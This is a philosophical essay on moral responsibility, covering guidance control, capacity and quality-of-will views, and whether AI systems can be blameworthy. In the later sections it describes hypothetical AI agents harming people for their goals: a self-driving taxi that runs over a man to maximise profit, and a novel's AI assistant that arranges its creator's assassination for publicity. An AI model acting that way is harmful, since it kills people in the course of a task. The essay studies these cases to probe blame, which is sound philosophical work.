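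Fischer and Ravizza argue in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that produces it is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. "Mechanism" here just means the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation.

Fischer and Ravizza assess the mechanism because of cases like Jones's. Suppose a policewoman at the next table gave Jones a good reason to leave the purse. He would begin to change his mind, Black would step in, and Jones would steal it anyway. No reason could stop him with Black there. But the theft came from ordinary deliberation, which would have led Jones to leave the purse if Black had not interfered. If Black had stepped in, a different mechanism would have produced the theft. So they keep the actual mechanism fixed and ask what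 it would do in situations that contain sufficient reason to act differently. Jones needs no access to these situations. We imagine them to learn what kind of process he acted from, just as we can judge whether a glass on a shelf is fragile by considering what would happen if it fell.

*Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (Brink and Nelkin 2013) adapts Fischer and Ravizza's grades of responsiveness for mechanisms and applies them to agents. A strongly responsive agent recognises a sufficient reason and acts on it whenever there is one. This is too much to require for responsibility, because every wrongdoer who had sufficient reason not to do wrong would escape it. A weakly responsive agent recognises and acts on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation, which is too little to require.

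Fischer and Ravizza's own standard, moderate responsiveness, is stricter about recognising reasons than about acting on them. Recognition, which they call receptivity, must be regular. The reasons that the mechanism would lead Jones to recognise have to form a pattern that other people can understand, and some of them have to be moral. If he took one policewoman at the next table as a reason to stop, but not two, we would doubt that he understood what was wrong with being caught. Acting on reasons, which they call reactivity, can be weak. The mechanism only has to be one that would lead him, in at least one situation, to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. They defend this by claiming that "reactivity is all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any.

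### Making a mechanism one's own

The ownership condition depends partly on the agent's past. As Fischer explains it, children gradually come to "take responsibility" for the kinds of mechanism they act from. Someone who has done so sees that his choices affect the world, accepts that he is a fair target for reactions such as resentment and gratitude because of how he chooses, and bases this view of himself on the evidence. Jones, who grew up in the usual way, owns his deliberation, whereas a man whose motives a neurosurgeon had secretly installed overnight would not own his.

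Mele objected with the case of Phil, a thoughtful man who has come to believe that moral responsibility is a useful myth. Phil still cares about other people and acts accordingly, but he no longer accepts that he is a fair target for resentment. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, answered that Phil is indeed not responsible. They compared him to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and so becomes passive about where his boat is going. The comparison is weak because the sailor cannot steer, whereas Phil can control what he does and only denies that this makes him a fair target. If a change of opinion were enough, a thief could escape responsibility by coming to believe that responsibility is a myth. By 2006 Fischer was willing to drop the requirement that a person accept being a fair target, while keeping the other two requirements.

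### A thief in ten situations

Suppose the purse that Jones steals belongs to a nurse who needs the money for her rent. To test the mechanism, take Black away and imagine ten other evenings in the same café. On each of them Jones deliberates in the same way and has a sufficient reason to leave the purse alone. On five evenings the reason is moral:

- The purse belongs to a child.
- It contains medicine that the owner needs that night.
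- The owner has just paid for his coffee.
- The waiter will have to make good the loss.
- He has promised his sister that he will stop stealing.

On the other five, the reason concerns his own interests:

- There is a camera above the coats.
- A policewoman is sitting at the next table.
- The owner is on her way back.
- He is already under a suspended sentence.
- A guard with a drawn gun is standing beside the coat.

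The figures below are invented. Each row describes a different version of Jones. The third column gives the result on Fischer and Ravizza's standard, and the fourth gives the result on a stricter standard that Brink and Nelkin prefer, which requires the agent to recognise reasons regularly and act on them regularly.

| Evenings on which he sees a reason to stop | Evenings on which he acts on it | Regular receptivity, weak reactivity | Regular receptivity, regular reactivity |
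|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| 9 | 3 | Passes | Unclear |
| 9 | 1 (the guard) | Passes | Fails |
| 9 | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| 1 (the guard) | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| 5 (his own interests only) | 5 | Fails | Fails |

He fails the test of strong responsiveness in every row because he stole the nurse's purse. In the last row, he recognises every reason that concerns his own interests and acts on all of them, but he fails both tests because he recognises no moral reasons. Brink and Nelkin would add that he might be criminally responsible if he can recognise what the law forbids.

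The second row is unclear because Brink and Nelkin deliberately leave "regularly" vague. The figures also mean little until we decide which situations to compare. If we replaced the five moral situations with five more armed guards, the thief in the third row would stop on six evenings instead of one, although nothing about him would have changed. Brink and Nelkin suggest sorting situations by the kind and size of the obstacle. To find out whether someone could have overcome a fear, for example, we should ask how she would deal with fears of about the same strength.

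The two standards give clearly different results for the third row, where Jones sees that he should not steal from a child but does it anyway, and only a drawn gun would stop him.

### The man who would not leave his house

Mele's agoraphobe, Fred, resembles the thief in the third row. Fred has not left his house in ten years, despite everything his family has tried, and he misses his daughter's wedding. But he is even more afraid of fire. If his house had been burning that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. So his mechanism is weakly reactive, and he seems to be responsible for staying at home. Mele thought this conclusion was wrong, assuming that Fred is not to blame for his phobia.

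Fischer and Ravizza accepted that Fred is responsible but denied that he is therefore blameworthy. A person can be responsible for something morally neutral, and they mean only that Fred is a candidate for praise or blame, unlike someone whose movements a scientist controls by stimulating his brain. That difference is real, but if people like Fred count as responsible and we still ought not to blame them, then deciding whom to blame depends mostly on a theory of blameworthiness, which Fischer and Ravizza leave for later. In 2006 Fischer was open to a stricter test with "spheres of responsiveness", under which a reaction in a remote and drastic situation might not count.

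Brink and Nelkin would excuse Fred, and they reject the claim about reactivity that a person who can act on one reason can act on any. The same reasoning would imply that a person who can recognise one reason can recognise any, yet Fischer and Ravizza require much more than recognising one reason for receptivity. There is also no psychological ground for thinking that a man who can leave his house when it is on fire can leave it at other times. Kant made a similar assumption. He imagined a man who calls his lust irresistible, and asked whether he would give in to it if he would be hanged immediately afterwards on a gallows outside. But a man who can resist when the alternative is death may be unable to resist in ordinary circumstances.

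This seems right about Fred, but it raises a problem for Brink and Nelkin about Jones, the thief. Fred stays at home because he is terrified, whereas Jones might take the child's purse because he has thought about it and prefers the money. The two could act on reasons equally often in other situations, yet few people would excuse Jones for being so determined. Brink and Nelkin say that a deliberate wrongdoer has no excuse if he had the relevant capacities, but they leave open whether having a capacity just consists in what someone would do in other situations. Jones's case gives them a reason to say that it doesn't. How often a person acts on reasons is evidence of what he is able to do, but when he fails to act on them, we also need to know whether something made it hard for him.

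### Assessing a mechanism or a person

We resent Jones, and it would be strange to resent his process of deliberation. For this reason, Brink and Nelkin think responsibility and excuse depend on what the person can do rather than on what his mechanisms can do.

Mechanisms are also hard to tell apart. We could say that Jones acted from ordinary deliberation, from deliberation while short of money, or from deliberation at the sight of an unguarded purse with nobody looking. The more narrowly we describe the mechanism, the fewer of the ten evenings test it, and under a narrow enough description he would always steal. Fischer and Ravizza need a principled way to choose between these descriptions.

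Ginet suggested asking instead about the agent as he actually was, with the dispositions he had and not those he would have had if Black had stepped in. This gives the result that Fischer and Ravizza want, because Jones as he actually was would have responded to the policewoman. Fischer liked the suggestion but doubted that it avoids the problem, since Ginet then has to say which of Jones's features belong to the agent as he actually was, including whether his being short of money counts.

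The difficulty remains, but it is easier to deal with in Ginet's form. People often have to judge what others can do, for instance when deciding whether to let someone drive them home, and they have a rough sense of which conditions matter. They have much less practice in sorting mental processes into kinds. The mechanism approach does have one advantage, which is that it would directly explain why Jones's usual good sense is irrelevant if he stole the purse under hypnosis. An agent-based account has to say that the hypnosis interfered with his abilities, so it needs a theory of interference.

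### Nelkin's rational abilities view

Interference is central to Dana Nelkin's *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility* (2011). According to Garrett's (2013) review, Nelkin holds that people are responsible when they are able to do what is right, or at least something good, for good reasons. She defines the ability to do something as having the capacities, skills and knowledge it takes, with nothing preventing or interfering with their use. This is close to a specific ability, as described in the entry on abilities. It also resembles capacitarian control, although Rudy-Hiller refers to a fair opportunity rather than an absence of interference.

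Her view, like Susan Wolf's, has the surprising consequence that blame requires the ability to do otherwise but praise does not. Someone who acts badly is to blame only if she could have acted well, which would have meant doing something else. If she acts well and for good reasons, she has already shown that she could, so it doesn't matter whether she could also have acted badly. People admire a firefighter who runs into a burning building no less when she says she couldn't have stood by.

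One argument for this asymmetry appeals to fairness. It seems unfair to make someone suffer blame for what she had no chance to avoid, while nobody complains about having had no chance to behave badly and so miss out on praise. Nelkin herself has doubts about this argument, because whether someone is blameworthy is a different question from whether anybody should make her suffer for it. She relies more on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Rosell (2014), in another review of *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility*, lays out the steps:

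1. If someone is blameworthy for doing something, she ought not to have done it.
2. If she ought not to have done it, she could have refrained.
3. So if she is blameworthy for doing it, she could have refrained.

The same reasoning does not show that praise requires the ability to do otherwise. If a person does what she ought to do, it follows only that she can do it, which is obvious because she does it.

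Rosell doubts that praise and blame differ so deeply. A teacher who gives a student an undeserved A has graded him as wrongly as if she had given him an undeserved F. And if people can deserve praise for acts that depend partly on luck in their abilities, it is unclear why they can't deserve blame for such acts too. Garrett objects that the failure of one argument that praise requires alternatives doesn't show that praise doesn't require them. That is true, but Frankfurt's case supports Nelkin's view that it doesn't. Suppose Black wants Jones to hand in a purse he has found and will make him do so if necessary, but Jones hands it in because he feels sorry for the owner. It is hard to see why Black's readiness to intervene should reduce the credit Jones gets.

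Nelkin can blame Jones for stealing the purse only if he could have left it alone, and she holds that he could. He knows what stealing is and has the self-control to walk away, and Black doesn't interfere with these abilities because he never acts. Brink and Nelkin grant that Jones could not have done otherwise in another sense, but they deny that blame requires an ability in that sense. They treat determinism the same way, holding that the past events that led to the theft interfere with Jones's abilities no more than Black does.

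The new dispositionalists reach a similar verdict by comparing Black to the packing material inside a vase, which would keep the vase from breaking but leaves it fragile. Black would likewise keep Jones from leaving the purse alone, but Jones still has the ability to do so. Vihvelin argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that Frankfurt's stories should not change anyone's mind about the principle, though she agrees with him that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. Christian List also keeps the ability to do otherwise, but places it at the level where we describe agents rather than particles.

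### Prevented from refraining, but never going to refrain

Jones would have stolen the purse even if Black had not been there to prevent him from refraining. Fischer and Ravizza hold Jones responsible because he acted from his own deliberation, which was responsive enough to reasons. Nelkin blames him because he was able to refrain and did not. If Black had stepped in, neither account would hold Jones responsible. Fischer and Ravizza would say the theft came from a mechanism that was not his own, and Nelkin would say Black had interfered with his abilities.

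On both accounts, the fact that he would have stolen the purse anyway is not enough to make him responsible. An addict with an irresistible craving may also be glad to take the drug, and would have taken it even without the craving. If the craving is what actually moved him, and he is not to blame for having it, he is not responsible on either view. It can also be hard to know what someone would have done if he had been able to do otherwise. With Jones, we only have to imagine that Black stayed at home. Some philosophers, including Susan Hurley, make a similar claim that people whose actions are determined would not have done otherwise even if they could have. Nelkin (2004), in *Irrelevant alternatives and Frankfurt counterfactuals*, points out that such claims are "interlegal". To assess one, we have to compare the actual world with a world that has different laws of nature, and it is far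 from clear what anyone would do there.

The accounts are harder to apply when the obstacle lies outside the agent. In a case Fischer discusses, John sees a child drowning, believes he could easily save her, and can't be bothered. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached her. John is to blame for not trying, but Fischer and Ravizza say he is not responsible for the child's not being saved, because he had no control over that. In a second version, the sharks are in a pen, and a man will release them if John jumps in. Fischer and Ravizza say John is responsible in this version, because we should disregard the man just as we disregard Black. Ginet sees no difference between the versions, since John could not have saved the child in either.

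Nelkin's definition does not clearly settle whether John was able to save the child. The sharks never interfere with him, because he never goes into the water. If she says they still prevent him from saving the child, she has to explain why Black does not prevent Jones from leaving the purse. She could say that free-swimming sharks are already in the way, while Black has not done anything yet. But the man with the pen has not done anything yet either, so she would have to say that John was able to save the child in the second version, even though he would have died trying.

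It also matters whether the obstacle is separate from the agent. Suppose that Black, instead of watching Jones, put a device in Jones's brain years ago that suppresses any decision to leave a purse alone. Tonight Jones makes no such decision, so the device does nothing. Fischer and Ravizza can set the device aside and hold Jones responsible if it is separate from the mechanism he acts from. If it is part of that mechanism, he is not responsible on their account, because the mechanism would never let him leave a purse alone. Nelkin has to decide whether the device is an idle interferer, like Black, or takes away Jones's capacity to refrain.

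## A self-driving taxi that runs a man over: is moral understanding required?

One version of Jones, the café thief, notices every reason that affects his own interests but no moral reasons. He fails both Fischer and Ravizza's test of responsibility and Brink and Nelkin's. Most people would still call him a bad man, and so would philosophers who base blame on quality of will, meaning the regard or disregard for others that an act expresses. Some of these philosophers think a machine could be bad in the same way.

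### Travis and Tesber

Altehenger and colleagues compare two taxis. Travis drives one of them, an SUV, and cares only about profit. He has learned that driving fast makes the most money and that obeying traffic rules usually pays, except when nobody is watching. Driving down a long, narrow lane one dark night, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive around him, and stopping or turning back would delay him significantly. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody will find out, so Travis runs the man over.

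Tesber is a self-driving SUV taxi with the same goal, and it has learned the same things about speed and traffic rules. It detects a man lying in the same kind of lane, infers that running him over is the most efficient way to maximise profit, and does so.

Travis seems blameworthy because he is indifferent to the man's life and acts accordingly. But Tesber seems indifferent too, so anyone who blames only Travis has to find a difference between them. The obvious suggestion is that only Travis is literally indifferent, and that Tesber's indifference is metaphorical, like the cruelty of the sea. Altehenger and colleagues try to show that Tesber's indifference is literal too.

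Altehenger and colleagues assume from the start that indifference is what makes Travis blameworthy. A capacity theorist would add that Travis is an ordinary adult who could have seen that the man's life was a reason to stop, and could have braked. If those capacities are also part of why we may hold him to account, then showing that Tesber is equally indifferent does not show that it is equally to blame. But Altehenger and colleagues argue only for blame in the attributability sense, which means judging the agent negatively, for example as "ruthless", and disapproving of what it did. It doesn't include resentment or punishment.

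### Blame for a missing desire

Altehenger and colleagues take their condition for blame from *In Praise of Desire* (2014), by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On this view, to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, which means wanting it for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Slightly simplified, the condition is this:

An agent is blameworthy for what it does if its behaviour makes sense in light of either an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good.

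A person can desire, or fail to desire, the whole of what is right or only a part of it. If utilitarianism were the correct moral theory, a person who wanted to maximise happiness would desire the whole. A person who wanted to tell the truth, relieve suffering or avoid killing people would desire a part.

The condition mentions desires, not moral opinions. Arpaly defends this choice with the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in. Huck deserves praise because he cares about Jim, even though his moral opinions are wrong. If good will doesn't require correct moral opinions, perhaps a lack of good will doesn't require any moral opinions, which would make it much easier for a machine to qualify.

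Tesber's only intrinsic desire on the road is for profit. Altehenger and colleagues argue that it ran the man over because it has no desire to avoid killing people, so it is blameworthy under (b). A combat drone whose only desire in combat was to kill people, legitimate targets or not, would be blameworthy under (a). A healthcare robot that acted on an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering would show good will.

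### Can a taxi want anything?

None of this applies to Tesber unless it has desires. Altehenger and colleagues consider four theories of what desires are.

On a simple functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Tesber does whatever it represents as most profitable, and it doesn't seek profit for the sake of anything else, so it desires profit intrinsically. A critic might reply that Tesber has no beliefs, because a belief must also influence what its owner says. Altehenger and colleagues answer that this requirement would deny desires to infants, most animals, and some adults who have largely lost the use of language through severe aphasia.

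Other functionalists hold that a desire is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour, just as a heart's function is to pump blood. In animals, states get their functions from evolution or learning. Tesber did not evolve, but most defenders of this theory accept that a designer can also give a state its function.

Arpaly and Schroeder themselves hold a reward theory of desire. Suppose Louis is learning to dance with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. The smile makes his brain more likely to release a learning signal, which strengthens the connection between seeing her step and making his own. On the reward theory, Louis has an intrinsic desire for people to smile at him because representing a smile directly affects his learning in this way. Many AI systems learn in a similar way, by reinforcement, and Altehenger and colleagues ask us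 to imagine that Tesber does so with profit as its reward.

This detail matters more than they suggest. Suppose the manufacturer trained Tesber by reinforcement and then fixed its weights before delivery, as developers do with a deployed language model. The taxi would drive exactly as before, but it would no longer have a working reward system, so on the reward theory it would seem to have no intrinsic desires and could not be blameworthy. It would be strange if Tesber's ruthlessness depended on whether it was still able to learn. A defender could return to the functionalist theories, which treat both taxis alike.

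According to the fourth theory, a desire is a disposition to have certain feelings, such as pleasure when one gets what one wants. This seems to count against Tesber having desires. Altehenger and colleagues reply that nobody has settled which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so we can't rule out that an AI system has them. That is true, but it gives us no reason to think that Tesber does. The case that Tesber has desires therefore rests on the other three theories, and one of those may no longer support it once Tesber stops learning.

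### Does the missing desire explain the death?

Tesber lacks a desire to avoid killing people, and it would have stopped if it had a strong enough one. This is not yet enough to explain the death. If aliens had given eternal life to every creature on Earth, the crops would not have failed, but nobody would explain a bad harvest by the absence of such aliens. The absence of rain is a much better explanation. Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish these two absences by requiring that the missing thing make a difference in nearby possible worlds. Rain meets this requirement because it could easily have rained.

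Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber could easily have had the missing desire, because its designers could have installed it or the taxi could have learned it. They use the same requirement to answer the objection that their account blames too many beings. Dogs and toddlers also do harm without any intrinsic desire for what is right. But in every nearby world, biology prevents them from having a sophisticated desire to avoid killing people, so its absence doesn't explain what they do. Altehenger and colleagues add that even if a toddler were blameworthy in the attributability sense, this would be less shocking than it sounds.

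The requirement has odd results. Suppose Tesber's hardware were so limited that nobody could have given it a concern for human life without rebuilding it. Tesber would then escape blame, while a taxi that drove the same way on a better computer would not. The difference seems to reflect what the engineers could have done and to have little to do with the taxi's will. Michael Smith ran into a similar problem with Blanking John, where the distance to a possible world in which John answers was a poor guide to what John could do.

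Travis's case raises a worse problem. If he were so hardened that no small change in his life would have made him care about the man, the missing desire would not explain the killing either. Nor could we blame him under (a), because there is nothing wrong with wanting profit. We therefore could not blame the most ruthless driver for being ruthless. A defender would do better to drop the requirement of nearby worlds, accept that some animals and small children are blameworthy in this thin sense, and stress that this implies very little.

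### A character that somebody else designed

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that no robot can be responsible, because its engineers gave it its character. They compare robots with people whose values someone has secretly manipulated. Altehenger and colleagues reply that philosophers who use manipulation cases usually want to know whether someone deserves harmful blame, and attributability blame need not be harmful. If Hakli and Mäkelä also mean to deny attributability, their argument fails because how someone acquired a trait doesn't change whether he has it. Travis is ruthless whether the cause was a terrible childhood or tampering by evil neuroscientists, though his history might make it unfair to punish him.

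This is a good reply, and it shows how modest the conclusion is. Altehenger and colleagues rely on the same modesty when they answer people who find it absurd to blame a taxi. They propose only to judge Tesber and disapprove of what it did, not to punish it or treat it badly. They add that if the conclusion is absurd, either Arpaly and Schroeder's condition or some leading theories of desire must be false, which would be worth knowing.

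Altehenger and colleagues think that by blaming a taxi, we can protest against what it did, show others which values we hold, and start a conversation about those values, if only with other people. A critic could say that blame would be useful in these ways even if Tesber were not blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues agree that usefulness might justify blaming something that isn't blameworthy, but they think something would still be wrong with the blame because it wouldn't fit its target, just as something would be wrong with laughing at a joke that wasn't funny.

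### JoJo and the ability to know better

Susan Wolf's 1987 essay "Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility" contains the best-known argument that a bad will is not enough for moral responsibility. The essay describes JoJo, the favourite son of a cruel dictator, Jo the First. He spends his childhood at his father's side, admires him, and grows up to share his values. As an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this kind of person, he answers that he does.

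JoJo's acts express his desires, which he fully endorses. He is clearly blameworthy under Arpaly and Schroeder's condition. Wolf doubted that he was responsible, because his upbringing had left him, through no fault of his own, unable to see what was wrong with his values. She concluded that a responsible person must also be sane, in a special sense that includes the ability to tell right from wrong and to correct herself accordingly.

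Wolf's case leaves room for argument about whether JoJo can recognise moral reasons. He has a normal human brain, he hears his victims scream, and some children of cruel parents reject their parents' values. Perhaps he has the general ability to recognise moral reasons but never had a fair opportunity to use it. He would then have an excuse, which would weaken with every year he spent away from his father's palace. If his upbringing instead prevented the ability from developing, he is exempt. Tesber is a clearer case for exemption, because it has no undeveloped moral ability that a better upbringing would have brought out, unless we count the possibility of reprogramming it.

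In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), R. Jay Wallace calls the required abilities powers of reflective self-control. They are the general ability to grasp and apply moral reasons and the general ability to govern one's behaviour by them. To have the first, a person must understand what a moral rule is for, so that she can apply it to situations nobody has described to her. Being able to recite the rule is not enough.

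Wallace argues for requiring them on grounds of fairness. To hold someone accountable is to make a moral demand of her and to resent her, or think resentment appropriate, if she fails to meet it. This is unfair if she lacks the general powers she would need to meet the demand. Wallace rejects an older approach on which blame is mainly a way of improving behaviour. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart held that a person is responsible if a suitable motive would have led him not to do what he did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wallace objected that this leaves out the attitudes involved in blame. On Smart's view, Tesber would be responsible almost by definition, because a fine large enough to outweigh the profit from running people over would give it a sufficient motive not to do so.

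Tesber fails Wallace's test. It follows traffic rules only when someone is watching, so it responds to witnesses and delays much as the self-interested Jones responded to cameras and policewomen. It never gives the man's life any weight. Travis behaves the same way, but we presume that he, as an ordinary adult, has moral abilities he is not using. The capacity account can therefore treat the two drivers differently even if their desires are identical.

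Someone might object that fairness is irrelevant to a taxi. If Tesber cannot suffer, resenting it for something it could not help does it no harm and gives it no grounds for complaint. Wallace could answer that a demand makes sense only if its target can understand it, so shouting "How could you?" at Tesber would be pointless even if it were not unfair.

### What do psychopaths know about right and wrong?

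Travis might be a psychopath, and then we couldn't simply presume that he has moral abilities, since many philosophers have thought that psychopaths lack them. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris traces this view back to the eighteenth century, when the physician Benjamin Rush proposed one of the earliest theories of the disorder. In the twentieth century, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley compared psychopathy to colour-blindness. He thought a psychopath can talk about good and evil without perceiving what other people perceive, as a colour-blind man can talk about red. If so, psychopaths would be real people who lack moral understanding but have most other abilities.

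The best-known evidence comes from the moral/conventional task. An experimenter describes an act that breaks a rule and asks whether it would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. Neil Levy's article *Psychopaths and blame* gives the standard classroom examples. Children as young as three think that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting and pulling hair are wrong whatever the teacher says.

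The psychologist R. J. R. Blair suggested that people learn this distinction through a mechanism that responds to others' distress and teaches children that hurting someone is a special kind of wrong. He compared it to the mechanism that makes many social animals break off an attack when their opponent shows signs of submission. If psychopaths lack the human mechanism, they should have trouble with the task.

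In 1995 Blair tested ten psychopathic men in a secure treatment facility. Researchers usually identify psychopaths with a checklist scored out of 40, with a threshold of 30. The men averaged 31.6, after an adjustment for four items Blair had left out. Six of the ten failed to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention as other people do. They treated breaches of convention as if they were moral wrongs, and denied that anyone's permission could make them acceptable. Blair had predicted the opposite error, that they would treat hitting someone as a mere breach of convention.

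Sackris suggests that men in a treatment facility had good reason to seem especially moral. Even if they were sincere, the result would be weak evidence of moral blindness, because a man who thinks talking in class is always wrong still thinks hitting people is wrong.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task to make this sort of pretence harder. They told participants in advance how many of the listed acts were moral wrongs, so anyone who labelled everything a moral wrong would lower his score. They tested 109 offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison. An offender's IQ predicted how well he did, but his total psychopathy score did not. Some individual components of psychopathy also predicted performance, so the study does not show that psychopathic traits make no difference.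 The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

Sackris goes a little too far in writing that every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed, because Blair himself reported in 1997 that children with psychopathic tendencies drew a weaker distinction than other children. But reviews of the wider literature mostly support Sackris. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and two colleagues reviewed 25 years of research and concluded in 2020 that diagnosed psychopaths appear as capable of moral judgement as other people. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Larsen argues that courts should stop using psychopathy assessments.

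Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies covering 4,376 people. Some studies asked participants whether they would sacrifice one person to save several, and psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers. Others measured how people justify their moral decisions, and the correlation was 0.10. Squaring these figures shows that psychopathy accounts for under 3 per cent of the variation in the first kind of test and 1 per cent in the second. The answer treated as unusual in the first kind was to sacrifice the one person, but many utilitarian philosophers would give the same answer, and they are not usually thought to misunderstand morality.

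Some people doubt that such tests measure the right thing. According to *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, standard dilemmas test abstract principles, and a person could do well on them without the feelings that normally guide judgements about causing distress. Whose standards an experimenter asks about also matters. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which some American online workers said whether they themselves found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their personal standards and in their understanding of what society thinks.

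On this evidence, a capacity theorist shouldn't exempt psychopaths as a group. Most of them seem able to recognise moral reasons, at least well enough to say which acts are wrong. We have less evidence about Wallace's second power, because these studies measure what people say, not what they can bring themselves to do. Some psychologists think that psychopaths know what is wrong and don't care. That alone wouldn't exempt them, because a man who doesn't care may still be able to stop, as Travis presumably is.

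Sackris argues that researchers have not found the missing moral ability because the brain has no separate faculty for moral judgement. People use the same general abilities to judge a lie as to judge a meal or a business plan, so an injury or disorder could hardly remove moral judgement and leave everything else intact. If he is right, nobody quite fits Cleckley's description. But his argument concerns human brains. An engineer can build a taxi that predicts traffic very well and gives no weight to human life, so Tesber can be morally blind in a way that perhaps no psychopath is.

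### Blame without moral understanding

T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert would reply that a morally blind person can still be blameworthy. Suppose a man breaks your wrist to get your phone. He knows that it will hurt, but he thinks your pain gives him no reason to stop. Talbert argues that you can resent him for this attitude even if he was incapable of seeing why your pain matters. He has still shown contempt for you by treating you as someone who doesn't matter, and you can protest that you do.

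Capacity theorists distinguish dismissing a reason from being unable to see it. A snake also gives no weight to your pain, but it doesn't hold you in contempt. Attributionists such as Scanlon and Smith agree about the snake, because they base responsibility on an agent's judgements about what counts as a reason, and a snake makes no such judgements. The man who took your phone judges that the phone is worth having, that your grip is an obstacle and that your pain is irrelevant. Scanlon and Smith think this is enough for blame, whereas Wolf and Wallace would also ask whether he could have judged differently.

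A psychopath who knows what morality requires may still have learned the rules without appreciating what it means to cause someone distress. Levy argues that when such a psychopath breaks a rule against harming people, his act expresses something less bad than the same act by a person who understands the harm. Levy also argues that intending the special kind of harm that can happen only to a person requires understanding what a person is.

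This difficulty is much greater for Tesber than for any psychopath. The taxi can classify the man in the lane as a human being and calculate that hitting him serves its goals better than waiting, without representing anything about what he will lose by dying. It is hard to see how an act could express contempt for a person if nothing in the agent represents what it is to be a person. Altehenger and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only that the agent lack a desire, but Tesber's fault then involves less than Travis's, because Travis knows what he is taking from the man.

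The attributionists also can't reach a verdict on Tesber until they know whether it makes judgements about reasons. Altehenger and colleagues deliberately don't claim that AI systems can do this. They mention that Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2023) come closer to claiming it. Babic and Johnson King argue that some decision-making algorithms tend to treat certain things as having evaluative significance, so people can appropriately resent how these algorithms treat them. If Tesber does make such judgements, it is responsible in every sense that matters on Smith and Talbert's unified view. Altehenger and colleagues find it implausible to combine that view with their own account.

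### Winston, who lacked empathy

A second imagined machine is Winston, the AI assistant of technology billionaire Edmund Kirsch in Dan Brown's 2017 novel *Origin*. Kirsch is about to make a major announcement, and Winston works out that the best way to publicise it is to have him assassinated in public during the live stream. Winston arranges for a religious fundamentalist to do it.

Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, use Winston as an example of a machine that is not responsible. They follow Hieronymi's interpretation of Strawson, on which the abilities that most members of the moral community have determine who belongs to it. Members must be able to feel attitudes such as resentment, to understand these attitudes as demands for better treatment, and to respond to them. Smith and Vickers count empathy among the ordinary human capacities and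 exempt psychopaths and Winston because both lack it. They also argue that the number of such machines makes no difference, just as we still would not blame three-year-olds for murder if they became a majority of the world's population.

Smith and Vickers move too quickly from a lack of empathy to exemption. They need to explain why lacking empathy exempts someone from blame when lacking sight, another ordinary human capacity, does not. The natural explanation is that people can't recognise moral reasons without empathy, and Smith and Vickers say something like this about Winston, who "cannot comprehend the moral implications" of the plan. But research on psychopaths gives little support to the idea that people with less empathy can't tell right from wrong.

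So the description of Winston omits whether it could recognize and respond to moral reasons, which is what a capacity theorist most needs to know. If Winston could explain why murder is wrong and would have dropped the plan in many similar situations, such as one where a child was standing next to Kirsch, it would have at least some of the abilities that Wallace requires, with or without empathy. If only a better way of getting publicity could have changed the plan, Winston is in the same position as Tesber. On Arpaly and Schroeder's condition, Winston is blameworthy in the attributability sense either way, because it wanted publicity, did not want to avoid killing people, and chose the plan accordingly.

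### Which kinds of responsibility could Tesber bear?

The strongest case for Tesber's responsibility concerns attributability. If it has intrinsic desires, we can literally call it ruthless, and a capacity theorist can accept that. But when Watson separated attributability from accountability, he was thinking of people who take a stand on questions of value. Tesber could want profit without taking such a stand, just as an addict can want a drug without thinking it worth having.

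Answerability is harder. Suppose engineers connected Tesber to a language model that could accurately report its calculations. If someone asked why it ran the man over, Tesber would reply that stopping would have taken four minutes. That reply explains what happened but doesn't justify it, and Tesber could not consider whether saving four minutes was worth a life. It cannot see the man's life as a reason to stop, so it is not answerable in Shoemaker's sense.

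Tesber cannot be accountable on the capacity account either, because it lacks both of Wallace's powers. The table shows how each view applies to Tesber as Altehenger and colleagues describe it.

| View | Attributability | Answerability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altehenger and colleagues | Yes | No claim | No claim |
| Scanlon, Angela Smith and Talbert | Only if it makes judgements about reasons | The same | The same |
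| Wolf and Wallace | Can allow it | No | No |
| Smith and Vickers | No, because it has no will to express | No | No |

A taxi with different training might be easier to hold accountable. Suppose Tesber's engineers had trained it to treat human life as a reason to stop, and it did stop for people lying in the road on nearly every night, in every kind of street, whether or not anyone was watching. Then one night it failed to stop, though its sensors were working and its computer was under no unusual load. There would be much stronger grounds for thinking that this taxi had a moral ability it didn't use than there are in the case of the original Tesber. A capacity theorist would have to take seriously the idea that it was to blame, as the rested surgeon was. The original Tesber is not accountable because its engineers never gave it any such ability, but this does not excuse the engineers.

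## A language model that must produce an output: what withholding would take

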